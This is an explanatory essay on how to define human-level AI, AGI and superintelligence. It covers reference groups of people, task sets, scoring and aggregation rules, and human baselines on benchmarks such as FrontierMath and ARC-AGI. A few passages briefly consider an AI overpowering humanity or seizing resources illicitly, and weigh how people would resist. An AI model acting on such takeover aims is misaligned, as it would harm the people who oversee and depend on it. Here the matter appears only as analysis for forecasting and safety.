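# Defining human-level AI by comparison with humans, and defining AI that could overpower humanity

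## What a claim of human level has to specify

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs as well as humans do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the field's pursuit of it back at least to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, an early meeting of AI researchers. Some people also warn that AI could one day overpower humanity, meaning that it would prevail over people who resist it. The claim that an AI is human-level and the claim that it could overpower humanity both compare AI with humans, and both need much more detail before they can be true or false.

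A program might do arithmetic without error, write reports that a manager would accept, and do most other desk work about as well as an average adult, yet be unable to learn a new job. After a month in an unfamiliar office, it would know the routines no better than on its first morning. Someone who watched it add up figures would rank it above any human, while someone who had to train it would rank it below a school-leaver on a summer job. They would disagree about whether the program is human-level even though they agreed about everything it does.

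### Six things to fix

A claim of human level must first specify a reference group, the people whose performance sets the standard. A program may write better reports than the median adult but worse ones than a professional analyst. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that, in published results, a claim of human level depends on the benchmark (the standard test in use) and on which people took it. The claim must also specify a task set, the list of tasks on which to compare the program with those people. A list of tasks that each take no more than an afternoon would not reveal a program's inability to learn a job. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that published lists differ widely. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", while a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in an average American home, which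 a program without a body cannot attempt.

Each task then needs a scale. Arithmetic can be scored by the share of sums that come out right, but reports could be scored by a reader's grade or by the price a client would pay. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of machines that replace every hairdresser by cutting hair slightly worse but far more cheaply. The machines score below hairdressers on quality but above them on what customers choose. The claim also needs a rule for combining the scores from all the tasks into one verdict. Perfect arithmetic makes up for some of what the program cannot learn if the rule takes the average score, but not if it takes the lowest.

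A claim of human level also has to specify the resources allowed, including money, time, tools and the number of copies running. AI Impacts raises the case of an AI that reproduces a person's behaviour but costs ten billion dollars a year. Finally, the claim has to specify the threshold for counting as human-level. The definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) range from succeeding at three out of five set tasks to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

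Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts most of this list into a formula. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually judged against human performance. Majumdar writes the claim that a system *A* is an AGI as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*). Here *T* is the family of tasks, *μ* is a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, *Π* measures performance on a task, and *B* is a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. The scores can be combined by averaging *Π* over tasks drawn from *μ*, or by taking the highest score *θ* that the system reaches on at least a share 1 − *δ* of the tasks, where *δ* is the tolerated failure rate.

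If the imagined program scores 1 on 90 per cent of tasks and 0 on the other 10 per cent, which take weeks of learning, its average is 0.9. Under the second rule, its score is 1 with a tolerance of 10 per cent and 0 with a tolerance of 5 per cent. The score also drops from 1 to 0 if *δ* stays at 10 per cent but the share of learning tasks rises from 10 to 10.1 per cent. Majumdar derives the general result that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as general.

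The formula does not refer to humans, so anyone who wants a human standard has to build it into the threshold. Majumdar objects that people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. This is right about the bare phrase, but it has much less force against a comparison with a named sample of people under stated conditions, which is ordinary measurement. Majumdar also points out that humans are themselves specialists, very bad at large sums, so matching them would not make a system general in any formal sense. That is a reason to distinguish "human-level" from "general", but it does not undermine the comparison with people.

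### Two definitions, two verdicts

Published definitions already classify the program differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The program meets this definition because learning a job is one task among many. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological model of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10 per cent, and reserves the name AGI for a score of 100 per cent. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the capability to keep learning new information. A program with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero on this one scores 90 per cent, so it does not count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0 on this ability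 in the 2025 assessment, and 57 per cent overall.

| | Genewein and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | the median human | a well-educated adult |
| Task set | cognitive tasks | tasks that test ten cognitive abilities |
| Scale for each task | standing relative to people | points for the tasks solved |
| Aggregation rule | a count: "most" tasks | a sum of ten equal parts |
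| Resources | no price in the definition | no price in the definition, though speed is one of the ten abilities |
| Threshold | median level | 100 per cent |
| The imagined program | passes | fails, with 90 per cent at best |

The program's pass depends on the word "most", and a strict reader who follows the definition's reference to its source could still fail it. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "Competent" level in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the upper levels as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and then above all humans. "Skilled adults" is a narrower group than "humans". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues also count learning new skills among the things a general system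 does.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by another group at Google DeepMind, comes closer to filling in all six blanks. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same access to tools. The tasks are sorted under ten faculties, such as reasoning, attention and social cognition, and the system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. This gives a profile that doesn't have to be reduced to a yes or no. Learning is one of the ten faculties, so the imagined program would probably fall below the median there, which the proposal treats as a sign of significant weakness.

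They would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose what goes on inside and the parts may not be separable. They concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and *From AGI to ASI*, where the rough median standard is detailed enough because the subject is what comes after AGI.

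### Human-like and human-level

A system is human-level if it achieves what people achieve, by whatever means, and human-like if it works as people do. The imagined program's arithmetic is well beyond human level but not at all human-like. The oldest test in the field shows what happens when a system has one of these properties without the other.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. This specification is fairly complete for its date, with human players for comparison, a task, a scale (the rate of wrong identifications) and a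 threshold. Turing added a time limit when he predicted that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

The game tests only outward behaviour, but it rewards resemblance to a human. A program could give itself away by being too accurate at arithmetic, and Turing accepted that a machine built for the game would have to make deliberate mistakes. In his specimen dialogue, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, which is too low by a hundred. The game is also too short, at five minutes, to reveal that a program cannot learn a job. Turing considered the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from a human, and called it very strong. He replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. That reply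 doesn't cover machines that play badly, so failure at the game is poor evidence about a machine's abilities.

Later definitions mostly drop resemblance. Morris and colleagues look at what a system can do and set aside its processes, because outcomes are easier to test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that this choice also removes consciousness and sentience from the definition. Burnell and colleagues make the same choice to stay neutral about how engineers build the system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the choice as one of several that reflect what people value in machines and in minds, and they would like researchers to argue for it openly. That seems fair, but it is still the right choice for questions about what AI could do to jobs or to human control, since those effects follow from what a system achieves.

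### AGI and superintelligence

The goal of human-level AI is older than the term AGI. Burnell and colleagues credit the term's first use to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain and are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The term adds a requirement of breadth to "human-level." For example, a chess program can be far above human level at chess but nowhere near AGI.

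Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly all domains. The idea goes back at least to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. His definition includes machine design because it covers all intellectual activities, but his argument would also work for a machine that surpassed people at machine design alone.

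Good's reference group is the cleverest single person. Genewein and colleagues use a much more demanding one, large groups of experts. As an illustration, they take tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who work on one problem for ten years, using only the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to beat them reliably in perhaps a tenth of the time. Without the limit on technology, the human standard would rise as tools improved, and in the extreme case the specialists could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They rejected this definition partly because it would suggest that humans had become obsolete, when people would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

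One can also define intelligence without reference to people. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. The score specifies a task set, a scale and an aggregation rule. Nobody can compute it exactly, and it is a continuum with no point marked as human level, so someone still has to decide where the median person, or the research field of ten thousand, belongs on it.

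### Variants of the term, and a proposal to drop it

Of the variants of human-level AI that AI Impacts distinguishes, the most useful two differ in the resources they allow. "Human-level at any cost" means that an AI can reproduce what a person does, however slow or expensive it is. "Human-level at human cost" means that it can replace the person at the same price. The two need separate forecasts. The first matters for how the public will react and for whether an AI might seize resources illicitly, because a single costly system could be enough. The second matters for wages and economic growth.

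The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 that AI Impacts describes used a stricter notion, high-level machine intelligence, which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the qualification. The imagined program fails this standard because it can't do every task, and a much better program might fail for the same reason. AI Impacts warns that, because machine abilities are uneven, the first system to match humans at every skill will be far above them at many, and much of what people predict for human-level AI may happen before any system qualifies. A looser standard, "competitive with a human", avoids this problem but includes too much. Even a microscope could count, since a company may pay more for one than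 for an employee.

The forum post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* recommends that people stop using the phrase. It argues that human ability covers a wide range and that intelligence has more than one dimension, as any pocket calculator shows. The phrase also lets people dismiss an AI because it lacks some particular skill or loses to a champion, although no human is best at everything either. And it may lead readers to think that the danger begins when machines become conscious.

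Readers answered that they needed a shorthand. One had always taken the phrase to mean average human intelligence. Another read it as anywhere from the 10th to the 100th percentile of human ability at the tasks under discussion, and wanted to keep it for hypothetical systems that are neither plainly below nor plainly above people. The author replied that passing the median is no more of a jump in risk than passing an IQ of 95 or 107. A shorthand is useful, since nobody can list six specifications in every sentence. But these two readers meant different things by it, so it is safe only when the speaker can give the full specification if asked.

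Even the long form leaves open whether an AI could overpower humanity. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* observes that a dangerous AI does not have to be a great composer or art historian, so it could fall short of human level on many tasks and still be a threat. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. More fundamentally, the measures discussed so far are scores, but whether an AI overpowers people also depends on how those people respond. The people who set the standard for an arithmetic test do nothing to lower the program's marks, whereas people under attack would cut its electricity or turn other AI systems against it, and it could respond in turn. A program with the same test results might therefore prevail over an unprepared opponent and lose to a prepared one.

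## Which humans set the standard

Whether an AI counts as human-level on an ordinary test can depend entirely on which people set the standard. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) look at the definitions of AGI published by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. All three compare AI with "humans", which could mean the best human at a given task, a random person, or the average of everyone. Some discussions compare AI with many people at once, or with all of humanity.

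Whether an AI counts as human-level can depend on which humans it is compared with. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which eight teams of gifted mathematicians spent four and a half hours on 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. OpenAI's model o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 5 of the 23, or 22 per cent. A random adult would probably have solved none. The model scored slightly higher than the average team, which solved 19 per cent, but lower than the best team, which solved 26 per cent. It was also well below the eight teams' combined score of 35 per cent, which counts every question that at least one team solved.

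The right comparison group depends on the question. Comparing AI with a random adult shows whether it can do what most people can do. An employer who wants to replace a specialist needs a comparison with working specialists, and someone asking whether AI could solve a problem that a whole field has failed to solve needs a comparison with that field. Even choosing a random adult requires deciding who is eligible. Burnell and colleagues require an upper secondary education because real situations call for knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling. The median of their sample is therefore probably a higher bar than the median human, the standard Genewein and colleagues use, but a lower one than the well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

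### The best person at each task

The most demanding standard based on individual performance is the best score anyone achieves at each task. This is the maximum of *s*ᵢ(*t*) over all people, where *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the score of person *i* at task *t*. To meet the standard at every task, a person would have to hold or share every record, which nobody does. On a smaller scale, no FrontierMath team matched the combined result of all eight. The best team solved 26 per cent of the problems, while 35 per cent were solved by at least one team.

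Such a standard also gets harder to meet as more people try, because each newcomer can only add records. Epoch AI notes that the composite gave the humans eight attempts at a question and the model only one. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI to match the highest human score in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They would want further scrutiny even of their most demanding example, a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

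In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Individual humans fail this test, since very few people could do leading research in quantum physics. He argues that the whole species fails too, because some tasks are beyond any unaided human. His examples include estimating a face from a recording of speech and recovering a password from the sound of typing, both of which narrow AI programs could already do in 2020. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the million fibres of an infant's optic nerve and reconnects them in a random order. The brain would receive the same information but would never learn to see as well.

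Yampolskiy adds that skills do not transfer easily between people, so no individual can acquire what he calls the "union function" of all human capabilities. In theory, software could acquire it by combining many specialised programs into one agent. He thinks such an agent would on average outperform any single person across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity seen as a single agent.

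Like Majumdar's point that humans are specialists, this separates "human-level" from "general" without undermining the comparison with people. Yampolskiy then argues that because his AGI can learn everything learnable, it is already a superintelligence, so the debate over how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". That conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, because defining AGI as a system that can learn everything does not determine how long engineers would need to get there from a system that matches a person.

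### A scale based on everyone alive

Peter Romero and colleagues want to keep humans as the reference but to replace convenient samples with the population of the whole world. Their paper, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, builds on an earlier framework called ADeLe, which rates how much a question demands on 18 dimensions:

- attention and scanning
- verbal comprehension and verbal expression
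- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- identifying relevant information, critical thinking, and knowing what one does and doesn't know
- modelling other minds
- logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning
- reasoning about space and physical objects
- knowledge of everyday life, and of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences
- atypicality, meaning how unusual the question is
- volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time that a competent person needs

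A language model rates each question from level 0 to 5 or more on every dimension. The levels are meant to reflect the share of the world's population that would succeed. If that share is *p*, the level is *L* = −log_B(*p*), so about one person in *B*^*L* would succeed. ADeLe used a base *B* of 10 for every dimension. Romero and colleagues test whether that base is right and estimate a separate one for each dimension.

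Romero and colleagues start from questions with known human success rates. One, from the international school test PISA, asks for a man's walking speed given the length of his pace, and 19 per cent of the 15-year-olds who took the test solved it. They give a language model the question, the answer, a description of the test-takers and their success rate, and ask it to estimate what share of all living people would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness. For each dimension, they keep only the questions on which no other dimension has a higher level. They express the estimated shares as powers of ten, average the exponents at each level, and fit a straight line through the averages. If the slope is *m*, the base is 10 to the power *m*.

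For knowledge, the slope is 0.71 and the base is 5.08. A question at level 1 should then defeat all but one person in 5. At level 2, one person in 5.08² succeeds, or about one in 26, and at level 5 one in 5.08⁵, or about one in 3,400. Under the original base of 10, level 5 would have meant one in 100,000. Other dimensions differ far more:

| Dimension | Base | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
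| Comprehension and expression | 1.60 | 1 in 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 131 | 1 in 3,400 |
| ADeLe's original assumption | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Volume | 31.95 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 33 million |

One person in ten reaches level 5 in comprehension, but only a few hundred people alive reach level 5 in volume, so a profile that shows an AI at "5" in both hides this difference. Romero and colleagues conclude that the scales for comprehension and spatial reasoning need harder questions at the top, and that those for volume and attention need extra levels in between. They also report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to humans in knowledge than in the other dimensions.

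The ratios between levels are more reliable than the absolute shares, because the simple rule ignores the fact that the fitted lines do not start at zero. Some of the lines also fit badly. The line for atypicality explains only 12 per cent of the variation, and the one for modelling other minds slopes the wrong way, probably because it is based on too few hard questions.

The human data come from five sources, limited to questions that need no pictures. PISA and TIMSS, another international school test, cover pupils aged about 9 to 16 in dozens of countries. ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, had nearly 97,000 participants in its original sample, about three quarters of them in the United States. UK Biobank, a British health study, gave 168,415 middle-aged and older adults two minutes to answer 13 questions. ReliabilityBench, the smallest source, has 189 residents of Britain and the United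 States. These samples are large by the standards of AI testing, but they include few adults outside rich countries, so most of the paper's claims about those adults depend on the language model.

Romero and colleagues check this step by asking five language models to infer the success rate of a full sample from that of a subgroup. On ICAR, the models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for using the subgroup's rate unchanged. On TIMSS, they were wrong by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13. Their ranking of the questions by difficulty was also less accurate than a ranking by the raw rates. The models did fairly well for countries such as the United States, England and Australia, but their estimates had almost no correlation with the real results for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

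The same check is impossible for the final step, from the samples to the world, because nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. The models also disagree about this step. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. The method handles the problem of incomparable scales well, but its present bases are rough estimates.

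A standard based on all living people would also include babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues point out that AI may therefore reach it more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults. Their answer is that the population only sets the units, much as the size of the Earth once set the metre, and that researchers can then place any group of people on the scale.

### Who takes the tests

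Most published comparisons use whoever was available. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps AI models to reason about what they see, takes its human scores from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | People | Conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | 30 minutes per game at most | upper-median number of actions among those who finished a level |
| GameWorld | two computer science graduate students | 100 actions for each of 170 tasks | result of the less experienced player |
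| AI GameStore | 106 recruits from the website Prolific | two minutes per game | median player |
| BabyVision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | all 388 questions | accuracy on each type of question |

"Human performance" means something different in each row, and nothing in a chart of the results would reveal it.

The headline claim in the first row is true but can mislead. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve 100 per cent of the benchmark's games, which come without instructions. The foundation invited people to a test centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them completed it. A game that eight out of ten people failed could therefore count as solvable by humans. Many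 games had six or more successful players, but an average member of the public would not score 100 per cent. The efficiency baseline also excludes anyone who failed to finish the level.

For its predecessor, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people made 13,405 attempts at individual puzzles, of which 62 per cent succeeded, although many of these puzzles did not make it into the final benchmark. The foundation describes this benchmark, like its successor, as fully solvable by humans. It is fair to summarise such tests by saying that humans can solve every puzzle or that a person solves about 62 per cent of them, but the two summaries set very different standards for a machine.

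Tests of expert work select people much more strictly. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI chooses and interprets experiments, hired 24 researchers with direct experience of their topics, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, and only the best attempt counted. The human standard is again a composite of record-holders, although with so few attempts per task the records might not stand for long. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures tasks by how long they take people, recruited through its authors' professional networks and used only the 495 correct attempts out of 733, so its times leave out people who gave up or got the problem wrong.

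In the FrontierMath competition, the organisers required evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, such as a PhD or a strong record in undergraduate contests. Participants could use the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. The winning team received $1,000, and participants who won no prize got $150. Most participants came from Boston's mathematics community, which has few specialists in analysis, and no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects. The organisers partly made up for this by choosing questions to suit the participants' knowledge. The model may have had a time advantage, since it needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

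Epoch AI then estimated what the teams would have scored on the full benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulties. Reweighting the results raised the average team from 19 to about 30 per cent and the composite from 35 to 52, and Epoch AI settled on a human baseline of 30 to 50 per cent. The same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37 per cent, but its actual score on the full benchmark was 19. Epoch AI acknowledges that this casts doubt on the method and suggests the human figures are probably too high as well. Even for one well-documented group of people, the human standard could be anywhere from 19 to 52 per cent.

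### How wide the human range is

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that all humans are close together on the scale of possible minds. If he is right, the choice of reference group matters little. In number of neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might then get from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day.

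The blogger Scott Alexander had found this convincing, but in 2017 he compared it with historical data in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. The data came from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which has since published more detailed figures. According to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs played at the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, but then took about 49 years to surpass the best players. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for the same progress in Go. Alexander notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game, yet in March 2016 one defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Progress in Go therefore looks like a six-month leap when measured from professional level, but like three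 decades of gradual improvement when measured from beginner level.

Grace's own explanation allows both sides to be partly right. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, so people can perform very differently even though their brains share nearly the same design. These differences therefore reveal little about how hard it is to build a better brain. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also concludes that the human range looks large in task performance but provides little evidence about the likely pace of AI. Alexander objects that this does not explain why the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

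Alexander considers several other explanations. Human brains may be built for tasks such as moving through trees, so that most people play chess with only a small part of their capacity. The human range would then be wide only for unnatural tasks. But driving relies on natural abilities such as recognising objects, and in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. A program might also be far better than humans at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range, but Alexander finds it surprising that this should happen so often. One of his readers gave a good explanation, that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance.

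Alexander's last explanation is that the human range really is wide. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread almost as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He calls brain volume a very weak proxy for intelligence, and it is too weak to show whether this explanation is right.

AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only 3 years, rather than decades, to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. Yudkowsky's side could also cite AlphaZero, which surpassed humans at chess and Go after hours of playing against itself. The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* rejects that example because the first programs to play as well as a weak human had appeared decades earlier. This is a fair point about the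 history of the field, but AlphaZero shows that one system can cross the whole range of human ability very quickly once researchers have found the right method.

Recent general-purpose systems have passed successive levels of human skill much faster than chess programs did. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, an analysis of scores from many benchmarks, estimates that on technical and scientific questions the leading models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecasts that they will reach the top performers around October 2027. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses the ADeLe scales and finds that, wherever it could make the comparison, language models overtook good pupils aged 13 to 14 (roughly the top fifth) in 2023 and 2024. Both papers depend on the kind of human data described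 above, and the first warns that such data are sparse.

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the pace of research as well as the width of the range. Investment, computing power and better methods could shorten the crossing from 49 years to 5 even if people differed just as much. The newer figures are therefore weak evidence that humans are close together, but they do help show how much the choice of reference group matters. In chess, a claim that computers had reached human level could have been right or wrong for half a century, depending on which human the speaker meant. On technical benchmarks, the same ambiguity lasts about three years between the average person and the expert and, if the forecast is right, about five years between the average person and the top performers.

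## Which tasks count and how scores are combined

People who agree on a reference group can still disagree about whether an AI is human-level, because they may have different tasks in mind or combine the scores differently. Suppose an AI scores 90, 90 and 10 out of 100 on three tasks, while the ordinary person who sets the standard scores 60 on all three. Whether the AI has reached the person's level depends on how one combines the three comparisons.

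### Dominance

The strictest rule is dominance. An agent dominates another if it is at least as good at every task in the set. The rule needs no weights or common scale, because it only uses which agent is better at each task, or whether they tie. It has a definite meaning once people agree on the list of tasks.

The weakness of dominance is that it leaves most pairs of agents unranked. A is better at the first two tasks and B at the third, so neither dominates. Adding more tasks can't change that, and it can end dominance where it exists. If a separate coin toss decided the winner at each task, the chance that one of two agents dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)^n for n tasks, which is one in four for three tasks and one in 512 for ten.

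Newer AI models dominate older ones more often than they would if a coin toss decided each comparison. In the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it scored higher on seven of ten cognitive abilities and the same on the other three. Comparisons between AI and people are rarely this clear, because current AI is far above human performance in some abilities and far below it in others. People in the field often call this uneven profile "jagged".

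As AI Impacts warned, an AI with uneven abilities will match people at every task only once it is far better than them at many. Suppose the three tests had no maximum score and A improved by 10 points a year on each. A would need five years to reach B's 60 on the third task, and by then it would score 140 on the other two, more than twice B's score. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, although their AGI only has to reach the median human on most tasks. An AI that dominated people would have to be stronger still. Dominance is therefore a good test of whether people still do anything better than AI, but it would give late warning of anything AI could do with its strengths alone.

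### Averages, minimums and weights

An average can rank any two agents, but different averages rank A and B differently:

| Rule | A (90, 90, 10) | B (60, 60, 60) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 60 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | B |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, and the harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. B gets 60 every time because its scores are all equal. All four rules belong to one family, the generalised mean:

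*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. The arithmetic mean has *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean has *p* = −1. The geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as *p* falls towards minus infinity. B overtakes A once *p* drops below about 0.79, so a rule slightly stricter than the arithmetic mean is enough to change the order.

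The arithmetic mean also needs weights. If the third task has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, A scores 90 − 80*w*. A beats B's 60 only if *w* is below 37.5 per cent, which is slightly more than the one-third it gets under equal weighting. Equal weighting doesn't avoid the choice, because the result depends on how finely the test's designer divides the tasks. If the designer splits the third task into two and A scores 10 on both parts, A's average falls to 50. The ranking can also depend on the units. If the first test is marked out of 50 instead of 100, A's scores become 45, 90 and 10 and B's become 30, 60 and 60, so B leads by 50 to 48.3. Rescaling a test like this never changes which agent has the higher geometric mean.

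Dominance avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how the tasks are weighted. If one agent is at least as good as another at every task, its average score is at least as high under any weights. But if it is worse at even one task, its average will be lower when that task gets nearly all the weight.

No rule is right for every purpose, but the intended use often settles the choice. Suppose that the scores are success rates and an office receives separate tasks of the three kinds equally often. A then completes 63.3 per cent of the tasks and B completes 60 per cent, which are the arithmetic means of their scores. If every job requires all three tasks in succession, and success at one does not affect the next, A finishes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 per cent of the jobs, and B finishes 21.6 per cent. An office that can use both agents and give each separate task to the better one completes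 80 per cent, more than either alone, so it hardly matters to that office which agent is better overall.

### An average of ten abilities

The most detailed published attempt to score AI against a human standard uses an arithmetic mean. Hendrycks and colleagues take their task set from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests go together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Each of the ten broad abilities in the assessment contributes up to 10 percentage points:

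| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The narrow abilities have their own weights. For example, avoiding invented facts is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieval, and neither model earned any of them. Anyone can apply the assessment, but they have to grade the system by hand from task descriptions and sample questions, so two graders may arrive at different totals. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores for only these two models, and Hendrycks and colleagues had published none for later ones, so the 57 per cent measures one model from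 2025 rather than current AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights greatly affect the total score. If knowledge, reading and mathematics each counted for 20 per cent and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74. If the three kinds of memory each counted for 20 per cent instead, it would score 44.

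However, the weights do not affect which systems count as AGI. Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so a system reaches 100 only with full marks on all ten. At that threshold, adding up the scores and taking the lowest one give the same result, as long as every ability has some weight. The definition therefore requires a form of dominance over its standard. That standard is also higher than it sounds, because full marks represent a person who has mastered everything tested, from calculus to musical judgement, rather than a typical graduate.

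The arithmetic mean affects only the partial scores, but it can make them misleading. The program that cannot learn a job could score 90 per cent, yet Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a condition to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also warn that developers can use a model's strength in one ability to hide its weakness in another. For example, a model that stores no memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it answers, using working memory in place of long-term memory. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks where material builds up over weeks.

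Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for failures, whereas real abilities depend on one another. A person with poor working memory also reasons less well, and the weakest part of a machine can limit the whole. Fourati computes the generalised mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure, agent A would score about 43 and B would still score 60. GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 per cent (the 58 comes from an earlier version of the assessment).

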